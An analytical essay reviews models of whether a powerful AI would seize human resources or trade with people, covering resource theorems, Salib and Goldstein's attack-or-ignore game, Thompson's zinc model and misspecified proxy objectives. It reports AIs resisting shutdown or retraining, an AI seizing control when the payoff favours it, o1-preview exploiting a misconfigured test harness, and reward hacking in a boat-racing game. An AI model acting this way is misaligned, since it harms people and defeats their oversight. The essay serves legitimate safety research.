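The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest utility. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. People live in one region, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call $h$.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back whatever resources the agent puts in and yields something extra. Solar panels are the intended example, since they take energy to build but later repay it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about an agent that could have a cheap lunch in $h$ without disrupting its plans elsewhere:

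- If the agent is indifferent to $h$, at least one optimal plan takes resources from it, because extra resources never hurt.
- If those resources would also let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from $h$.
- If the agent cares somewhat about $h$, every optimal plan still takes resources from it, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the state of $h$ could matter to the agent.

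The proof of the second theorem compares a plan that takes nothing from $h$ with one that takes resources from $h$ and spends them elsewhere. The second plan is better because the agent doesn't care what happens to $h$.

These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, which could be the sunlight on one roof. To show how it might take everything in the region, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit permanently. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but is indifferent to the bits in $h$.

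Suppose $h$ has four bits, the rest of the universe has ten, and all of them are 0. If the agent spares $h$, it has to burn five of the ten bits to switch on the other five. If it burns the four bits in $h$, it can switch on four of the ten, then burn three of the remaining six to switch on the other three. It ends with seven 1s instead of five, so it burns everything in $h$.

An agent that also values 1s in $h$ doesn't leave the region alone either. It switches bits to 1 where it can and burns nearly all the rest, so people who wanted some other pattern lose it.

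As in the power-seeking theorems, people are only part of the environment, so they cannot defend their region or offer the agent anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the main agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in regions that contain those agents.

### Plenty elsewhere

The total is not fixed in this model, because a cheap lunch adds to it. The argument depends on the assumption that the agent could always use more. Suppose it starts with ten units of stored energy. It can then switch on all ten bits outside $h$, and the bits in $h$ are worth nothing to it, so the second theorem no longer applies. Some optimal plans still strip $h$ of its resources, but others spare it, and even the slightest disadvantage to going there, or the slightest concern for people, would be enough to save it.

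This reply is narrower than the common one, which is that space contains so much matter and energy that an AI would not bother with Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer the common reply by saying that the agent can take the resources of both. In the example, ten units are enough only because there are ten bits to switch on, and if there were an eleventh, the agent would want to burn a bit in $h$ again. They estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in living matter. The living matter holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, but an AI would have reason to take it if collecting it used less energy than it contains.

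Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies similar reasoning within a single system, which gains by moving resources among its parts until an extra unit adds the same expected utility in each. Both cases depend on the value of the next unit rather than the size of the total. More resources elsewhere therefore protect people from an AI whose needs those resources can satisfy, but not from one that can always use more.

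### Trade or force

Critics have also argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal, so a powerful AI would behave well in order to trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade, but only as long as it gains more from trading than from taking the resources. They think trade could well be the better option if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might gain far more by rearranging the human region, and it would do so with little regard for whether people could still live there.

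An AI may be strong enough to threaten people but not certain to win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such an AI is less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful systems suggests, because it is less likely to succeed and so has less reason to try.

### What a larger total changes

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that a very large expansion of resources would make fighting over them unattractive. Suppose two parties each start with half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, far less than it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other party gets 100, which is 200 times what it had. A tenth of the new total exceeds half of the old one whenever the total grows more than fivefold.

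Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. After a thousandfold expansion, an equal share is worth 6.9 more than the original holdings (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Taking 90% instead of 50% adds only another 0.6. Trying to take that much invites conflict, in which a party could lose everything it would have gained, so Drexler concludes that it is better to aim for a reasonably fair division.

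However, with logarithmic utility, the larger share adds the same 0.6 whether the total is 1 or 1,000. A larger total only makes this benefit small compared with the gain from growth, and gives each party more to lose in a fight.

Drexler acknowledges a related problem in his 2024 article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A logarithmic utility function assigns the same value to going from \$100,000 to \$200,000 as to going from \$100 million to \$200 million, but most people would care much more about the first. Their utility therefore seems to flatten faster than a logarithm, which strengthens Drexler's argument for people, though not necessarily for an AI.

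### The fight-or-share calculation

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not Drexler's, shows when growth discourages fighting. Two sides start with one unit each. If they share, each ends up with $G$. If one side fights, it gets $2G$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise left with 0.1. With logarithmic utility, fighting is better when

$$p\ln(2G)+(1-p)\ln(0.1)>\ln G, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{\ln(10G)}{\ln(20G)}.$$

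Without growth ($G = 1$), that side needs more than a 77% chance of winning. With thousandfold growth, it needs more than 93%. The table also shows the results if utility is linear (every unit is worth the same) and if the loser's remainder grows with $G$.

| Utility | What the loser keeps | Chance of winning needed, $G = 1$ | Chance of winning needed, $G = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
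| Logarithmic | 0.1 × $G$ | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.1 × $G$ | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Growth matters much only in the first row, where the loser gets none of the new wealth. On a logarithmic scale, falling from 1,000 to 0.1 is a much larger loss than falling from 1 to 0.1. But a defeated party might still benefit from cheap energy and new medicines. If it keeps a tenth of what peace would have given it, its loss on that scale is the same however rich the world is, and growth doesn't affect the decision.

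So growth alone does not bring peace, because the decision to fight also depends on the shape of the utility function, what the loser keeps and the odds of winning. A side that is certain to win fights in all four rows, because $2G$ is more than $G$. Under the first row's assumptions, a side with a 99% chance of winning would also fight unless $G$ exceeded about $6 \times 10^{28}$. A certain winner would still prefer fighting to an equal split unless the fight destroyed more than half of the total. The exception is an AI that needs no more than its peaceful share, since it would gain nothing by winning. This is one reason Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources.

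*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes that an AI that tries to take control will succeed. In its model, the AI earns a reward $r$ at each step, and people have some chance of shutting it down at each step unless it takes control. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about $50r$. Taking control is worth $99r$ minus a one-time cost, so the AI does it whenever the cost is below about $49r$. If the attempt could fail and failure meant immediate shutdown, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer trying, even with no one-time cost.

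Growth can make this AI more aggressive. Suppose $r$ is 1 and taking control costs 60. The AI cooperates, because the cost is above the limit of 49. If $r$ doubles to 2 and the cost stays at 60, the limit rises to about 97, so the AI takes control.

### Do AI systems have logarithmic utility?

Drexler's examples are about people and countries, and an AI might value resources differently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens in a game and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3, and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk neutral. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other tokens would have taken any sure amount, however small, to avoid ending up with nothing.

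Newer models in the study were generally closer to risk neutral, which would put them nearer the linear rows of the table. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and was more cautious and more sensitive to context. The evidence is weak here because the bets were small and all had even odds. An agent with logarithmic utility and large holdings would also be nearly neutral about winning or losing 20 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it valued each extra token, and they caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

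### Unequal bargains

The calculation uses a closed list of two options, an equal split or a fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model from the study of war in which the two sides can agree on any division. War destroys resources, so if the sides agree on their chances of winning, some division is better for both than fighting.

In the first row of the table with $G = 1{,}000$, an AI with a 95% chance of winning would rather fight than accept half of the 2,000 units. It would accept 1,219 or more, which leaves people up to 781. If people also have logarithmic utility, they would settle for less than one unit, because they would probably lose a fight. The most they could keep falls to 189 units if the AI's chance of winning is 99%, and to 20 if it is 99.9%, which is still far more than the one unit they started with.

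Relaxing the closed list therefore changes the conclusion. A strong AI gets better terms, and fights only if no acceptable deal is available or the sides don't trust each other to keep one. Goldstein thinks trust would be a serious problem. An AI whose abilities are growing quickly could demand better terms later, and people who foresee this might attack while they still have a chance. The AI could anticipate that and attack first. The sides might also disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and no such war has happened.

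Goldstein sets aside AI systems that are far stronger than people, because conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap in strength widens. He compares this case to people stepping on anthills.

### First claims

Growth could itself cause conflict if the new resources go to whoever claims them first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically. Claiming the solar system's resources could make a country dominant only if the contest is winner-takes-all, for example if a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of them. Otherwise, claiming them might lock in dominance the country already had. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges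 that rapid technological progress could bring.

Suppose that $G$ is again 1,000, but one side expects to be slower and get only 200 of the 2,000 units. With logarithmic utility and a remainder of 0.1, the slower side will fight if its chance of winning is above 77%, the same as with no growth. The faster side expects 1,800 units and would need about a 99% chance of winning to fight. So expecting an unequal race gives the slower side a reason to fight before the claims are settled, even though not fighting would still make it 200 times richer.

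Agreeing in advance on who gets what would remove that reason, but some resources are hard to divide by agreement because they make their owner stronger. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, where control of the high ground would have given either side a decisive military advantage. Energy could also strengthen its owner, who could use it to run more AI systems and then renegotiate the deal.

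Drexler's argument also requires the parties to treat the expansion as a single decision, as the 2024 article acknowledges. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. A party that looks only one doubling ahead, and would keep a tenth of its current holdings if it lost, fights whenever its chance of winning is above 81%. This threshold is the same at every doubling, so it never rises to the 93% that applies to the expansion as a whole.

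Drexler's best reply is in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which concedes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security" and adds three points. First, nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may have secret capabilities and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would go. Second, AI could help build defences quickly and on such a scale that attacking would be pointless. Third, negotiated inspections could protect other secrets while revealing whether anyone was preparing to strike. A slower party could then let others become much richer without having to fear them.

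These additions lower the attacker's chance of winning and make bargains easier to trust. But they relax only the assumptions of a static environment and fixed institutions, and leave the assumption of fixed resources in place. They also work only if the defences and inspections are ready in time. Uncertainty does not reliably prevent a fight either, because one wrongly confident side can start it.

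Drexler also answers Omohundro by arguing that highly capable AI need not pursue open-ended goals. People could divide large projects into bounded tasks, each with a deadline and a budget, and an AI that does such a task well uses fewer resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise list avoiding powerful autonomous utility maximisers as one of two solutions. The other is to give such systems the right goals for the regions where people live.

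## Trade between humans and AIs: scarce AI labour and secure property

Even people with no resources to bargain over could sell their work. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than humans at every task. The argument uses comparative advantage, a standard idea from trade economics. It holds only if AI labour stays scarce, which assumes a static environment, and if an AI buys what it wants instead of taking it, which assumes a closed list of options.

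### Designs and meals

Suppose an hour of AI labour produces either 100 designs or 50 meals, and an hour of human labour produces either 1 design or 5 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 designs for every meal it cooks, while the human gives up only 0.2 of a design. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, and both sides gain if the AI trades the human between 0.2 and 2 designs for each meal.

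At a price of one design per meal, suppose the AI wants 20 meals. If it cooks them itself, it has time left in the hour for 60 designs. If it spends the whole hour on designs and buys the meals, it ends up with 80. The human cooks for four hours and receives 20 designs instead of the 4 they could have made. (An AI doesn't eat, but meals can stand for any work that people do relatively well, such as maintaining servers.)

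Smith's example is a medical appointment. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce \$1,000 of value as a doctor or \$2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces \$200. The human should see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so, because the AI has more valuable work to do. This holds only if the AI can't do both jobs at once. Smith therefore needs something that limits AI but not people, and proposes computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use.

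### The price of another AI-hour

Now suppose that anyone can get another AI-hour for $k$ units of some resource, such as energy. The AI cooks five meals in a tenth of an hour, so nobody will pay more than $k/10$ for an hour of human cooking. The limit for an hour of human design work is $k/100$. People may still gain by selling their labour, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that $k/10$ is enough to live on.

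A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. A cook who works eight hours a day must earn 0.3 kilowatt-hours per working hour to cover that, even ignoring the energy lost in growing food. If the cook earns at most a tenth of an AI-hour per hour of work, an AI-hour must trade for at least 3 kilowatt-hours. If it trades for only 1, the cook can earn at most 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day, a third of what their body uses.

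Some of Smith's readers objected that computing would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI's most productive uses and so raises the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. This is right if the amount of AI is fixed, but if owners can add more, they will do so until the last AI-hour is worth only what it cost them. Higher demand might raise the price of energy, and with it the dollar price of an AI-hour, but food would become more expensive too. The cook would still earn at most $k/10$, measured in energy.

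Smith recognises this danger and compares it to what happened to horses. After the car arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and care they needed had become more valuable in other uses. If energy were the only constraint on computing power, it might be profitable to let humans starve and run more AI. Smith doubts that it will be. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that chips have bottlenecks of their own.

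Smith's 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives more prominence to the condition that AI must face a constraint that doesn't apply to people. It favours laws to keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. Without the assumption of scarce AI labour, comparative advantage supports the conclusion only in combination with a forecast about chip production or new legislation.

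### What the wage models assume

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, this is because most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing.

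In the long run, wages in this model approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do. This is the same limit as in the cooking example, where a human-hour is worth a tenth of an AI-hour. Labour's share of total income approaches zero, but wages do not. Suppose people work 100 hours in total, worth 10 AI-hours. If AIs also work 10 hours, people earn half of all income. If AIs work 990 hours, people earn 1%, although each person still earns the same amount.

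The result depends on what the model includes. Restrepo's slides assume constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output. The basic model has two inputs, people and computing power. It leaves out land and energy that people and AI would compete for, so it can't show whether AI would price people out of food.

Smith also summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. As AI improves, skilled human labour is confined to fewer and fewer tasks, but it stays valuable because the machines' work still depends on it. If machines take over the last task, human labour becomes a poor substitute for them and wages collapse, though not to zero. If a few tasks always require people, wages can instead rise without limit. Scarce land and energy could push wages down in the long run, while innovation could push them up.

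None of these results guarantees a living wage. People whose pay fell too low would have to live on what they owned, such as land or shares in data centres, and could be very rich if they owned enough. Abundant AI labour therefore makes secure property more important.

### Taking instead of trading

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) joins Benson-Tilsen and Soares in rejecting the idea that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space is so big. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion is \$77, and Arnault will not give someone \$77 just because he can easily afford it.

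Yudkowsky argues that gains from trade don't guarantee that people could pay for the sunlight. He accepts that a more productive country can benefit from trading with a less productive one. In his example, trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive country five out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries' workers go on existing, and it doesn't compare trading with a country to taking its land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always find peaceful trade with Native Americans more profitable than taking their land.

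The cooking example can show when an AI would gain more by taking a person's land than by trading with them. Suppose a person lives on a plot of land, works eight hours a day, and sells the AI 40 meals at the lowest worthwhile price, 0.2 designs each. The AI gives up 8 designs for the meals instead of the 80 it would have given up to cook them itself, so it gains 72 designs a day. If the sunlight on the plot could power one more AI-hour a day, the AI would gain 100 designs a day by taking the land. Ignoring what the AI would lose in seizing the land, trade is better for it only if the plot would power less than about 43 minutes of extra work a day.

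An AI short of chips rather than energy could do no extra work with the sunlight, so it would have no reason to take the plot. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this distinction with an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it would rather pay people to maintain its servers than use its own computing power to steer robots, but if it is short of energy, it would rather seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein think a more capable AI might solve its energy problem, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead.

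Yudkowsky's argument also requires an AI that can always use more energy. He argues that training produces such systems, citing a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview in which the target software had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had the copy print the answer. This shows that the model persisted at an assigned task, but not that it sought resources for anything else. Yudkowsky adds that companies will replace an easygoing AI with a harder-working one because it is more profitable. That seems likely, although customers also pay for work that stays within a budget, as in Drexler's proposal for bounded tasks.

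An AI that cared even slightly about people could spare them and give up very little. Yudkowsky estimates that powering every human body would take 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI care even that much.

### Why both sides attack by default

Salib and Goldstein ask whether new legal rights could make trade more attractive than force. They consider misaligned AIs that can reason strategically and are powerful enough to have some chance of defeating humanity, but would take a serious risk by trying. Current law treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI is misaligned has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be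 shut down.

In their model, "humans" and "AIs" each act as one player and choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutdown and retraining. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

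The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters and reflects assumptions that a successful attacker gains a lot, that striking is better than waiting to be struck, and that the most is destroyed when both sides fight. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the situation differently, for example as a game in which each side would prefer peace if it expected peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is common in models of conflict and the hardest case to solve.

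### Rights against deletion

A natural first reform would give AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed, but humans could still make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, AIs that obey would then get 1,500, compared with 1,000 from a war, and humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone. The outcome would be peaceful, though not very good for the AIs.

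But whether the right works depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, obedient AIs still need more than 1,000, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AIs. Together they need more than 4,000, which exceeds the 3,999 available, so no version of the right works. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement in the AIs' treatment leaves humans worse off. AIs that expect humans to withdraw the right later have a reason to attack now.

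### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without property rights, the AI could not keep its computing time, and if it could not sue, its customers could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

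In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can then make another. An attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. The choice at the start becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trade is now the best reply to trade, but attack is still the best reply to attack. Contracts therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and each side has to trust the other. If trade is worth $V$ in total, it is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will trade is above

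$$\frac{1{,}000}{V-4{,}000}.$$

If $V$ is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. The threshold falls to 50% when $V$ is 6,000 and to about 17% when it is 10,000. So when the sides distrust each other, $V$ has to be well above the payoff from an attack.

Salib and Goldstein think the law could help to build this trust. They suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would be a real sacrifice and therefore a credible sign of good intentions. They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from groups whose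 members could all do useful work and that could not eliminate each other with little loss to themselves.

### When the deals might end

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. But with a discount factor $\gamma$, even an endless series of deals has a finite value, $3/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. A side less patient than that will attack no matter how long trade could last.

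How patient each side must be depends on how often they trade. Each must value a deal a year from now at no less than about 80% of a deal today if they trade daily, or about 99% if they trade monthly. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If each deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, perhaps because a new machine could replace human workers, the expected value of trading is 3,000, and attacking is better.

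The model may also understate the appeal of a late attack, because a side that attacks gets a total of 5,000 however much it has already earned. The article's appendix illustrates this with a three-round example. Each round of trade is worth 4 to each side, a one-sided attack brings the attacker a total of 10, and a mutual attack leaves each side with 2. Three rounds of trade are worth 12, so neither side wants to attack a side that is trading.

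But if the attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking in the last round would bring 18 (8 from trade and 10 from the attack). Both sides would expect an attack in the last round, so they would have nothing to lose by attacking in the second, and by the same reasoning they would attack in the first. A war might destroy savings, but people would keep the benefits of a vaccine they had already taken, and an AI would keep the prime numbers it had found.

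Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. That avoids the problem as long as neither side can predict when the game will end. An AI that expected to automate the last useful human job within a few years might be able to predict this.

### Who would enforce the contracts?

Courts can fine an AI for breaking a contract only if the AI can't ignore them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had no use for human labour. They write that humans would die whether or not such an AI had rights.

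They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because it would need to win without much risk and prevent the losing side from destroying things the AI wanted. People could prepare, for example by building a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humanity lost a war. Even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier. These measures go beyond contract law and relax the assumption of a static environment, since people's defences would improve along with the AI.

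Rights could also help an AI become that powerful, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to do either without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI with property and customers has something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it. But if it secretly broke the rules and became that powerful before anyone noticed, those penalties would no longer deter it.

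They answer this objection by arguing that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights only delay it. They admit the delay could make the war harder for humans to win. Their answer also depends on the first payoff table. If people could keep a moderately powerful AI under control, or if both sides would have left each other alone anyway, giving it the means to become rich could create a new danger.

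### Cooperation without an enforcer

Economists have studied how weak groups deal with bandits and dictators whom no court can punish. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this work to an AI that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. The resource in the model is zinc, which people produce and the AI needs to make paperclips. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for people than the last:

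| Situation | What the AI does instead of taking everything | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs people less than tolerating it |
| People can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes only some of the zinc | The AI is patient enough |
| One AI rules everyone | Taxes people | The AI is patient enough |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays for zinc in advance | The AI is willing to wait for delivery |

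A ruling AI taxes people because they would produce less after losing everything. Suppose it can take $S$ once and then $s$ in every later period, or collect a tax of $T$ in every period. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, it prefers the tax if

$$\gamma \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 40 and $s$ is 10, then $\gamma$ must be at least 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to meet such a condition easily, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

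This assumes that $s$ is smaller than $T$, because the AI depends on people to produce the zinc. But an AI that could run the mines itself might get more from them after removing the people. If $s$ rises to 60 in the example, seizing everything brings 100 now and 60 in every later period, while the tax brings 40 in every period. Seizing is then better at any discount rate, and a more patient AI gains more from it. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient. Once human labour is worth less than the resources people occupy, the AI no longer has to be impatient for that outcome to occur.

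Thompson expects the AI to need people because of comparative advantage. The AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people do, but its computing power might be better used for something like interstellar engineering. The argument for restraint therefore depends on AI labour being scarce, as Smith's argument about jobs does.

The last row of the table depends on a similar assumption. People produce only enough for themselves until the AI pays them in advance, which works because the AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Thompson assumes that the AI would then rather ignore people than take the little they have. That makes sense if all they have is a small amount of zinc, but the AI might also want the land under their houses.

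Even when the AI holds back, people may not live well. Thompson notes that a patient AI could treat them as a slave owner would, providing food, healthcare and education only as far as these raised production. An AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to enslave or rob them, but its pollution might still harm them. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. They would need to offer something it wanted and could not more easily make or take for itself.

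## Misspecified goals: one budget and an objective set once

An AI whose goal doesn't include clean air can harm people by polluting, even if it wants nothing they own. An AI built to help people could do the same if they left something out of its instructions. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) repeats a familiar example about teachers. Test scores may be a fair sign of good teaching, but a school that pays teachers by their students' scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing video game, it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

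The argument about advanced AI has a stronger conclusion, that a capable enough machine with an incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than they were before they switched it on. A well-known proof of this assumes that everything people value competes for one budget and that they choose the machine's objective only once.

### The model and its theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by $L$ attributes. Attribute $i$ has amount $s_i$ and minimum $b_i$. People's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A constraint function $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute and can't exceed zero, so once it reaches zero, more of one attribute means less of another. People can't change the world themselves. They give a robot a proxy objective $\tilde U$ that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

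The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. If an unnamed attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named one. This would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have stopped there.

That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is harmful. The main one is that, for every level of utility $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push people's utility to that level or below if the minimum of at least one unnamed attribute is low enough. This is true for every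 incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it names. Without compactness, this fails for some proxies.

Diminishing returns are what usually make the condition true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is how much utility people gain by spending a little more of the budget on it. The condition holds if, among other things, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as people get more of it. If people instead valued every unit of two attributes equally, the robot could swap one for the other without harming anyone.

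The paper's main example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in its objective. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. It rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to about 14 as the system reduces diversity and well-being to zero. Designers who saw only the rise would think the system was a success.

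The theorem describes what happens in the limit, not how soon the losses begin. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) also mentions a concern that the results may not apply to current real-world settings.

### A larger budget

A smaller example, not in the paper, separates two assumptions that the model combines. People's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, the robot maximises $x$ alone, and $x + y$ can't exceed a fixed total. Both $x$ and $y$ start at 5.

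| Total | $x$ | $y$ | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | About 0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 999.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 6.2 |

Making the total ten times larger does not save people if the robot still reduces $y$ to 0.1. A total above about 250 would save them, but only if $y$ stops at 0.1. If the robot can keep turning $y$ into $x$, people's utility falls without limit as $y$ nears zero, whatever the total.

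In the last row the robot can't turn $y$ into $x$, so $y$ stays at 5 and growth makes people better off. The argument therefore depends on the robot being able to convert $y$ into $x$, not on the total being fixed. What can be converted depends partly on the machine. An ordinary chess program can't turn a hospital's electricity into better moves, but an agent that can buy or break into computers might be able to.

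### Changing the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the unnamed attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain for people. In the example, the robot would hold $y$ at 5 and could raise $x$ only if the total grew. But the robot must then avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The remedy doesn't protect anything the robot damages before someone adds it to the protected set.

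The other remedy relaxes the assumption that people set the objective once. At regular intervals they look at the world and keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. These checks guarantee nothing if the robot might destroy a great deal of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$, in which case the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces unnamed attributes only as much as it must to increase the named ones. If people name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, an increase in the proxy is also an increase in utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its state at the last check.

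The faster the robot moves, the more often people need to check on it. Suppose the total is 10, the world starts at (2, 8) and people name $x$ as the objective. Utility rises from 2.8 to 3.2 as the robot moves to (5, 5), and then falls. If the robot moves one unit a day, people who check every three days can stop it at the best point. People who check weekly will find the world at (9, 1) with a utility of 2.2, lower than at the start. They can then name $y$ and have the robot go back, unless $y$ is something nobody can restore, like a species or an archive. They also need a robot that lets them change its objective, which is the subject of the off-switch argument.

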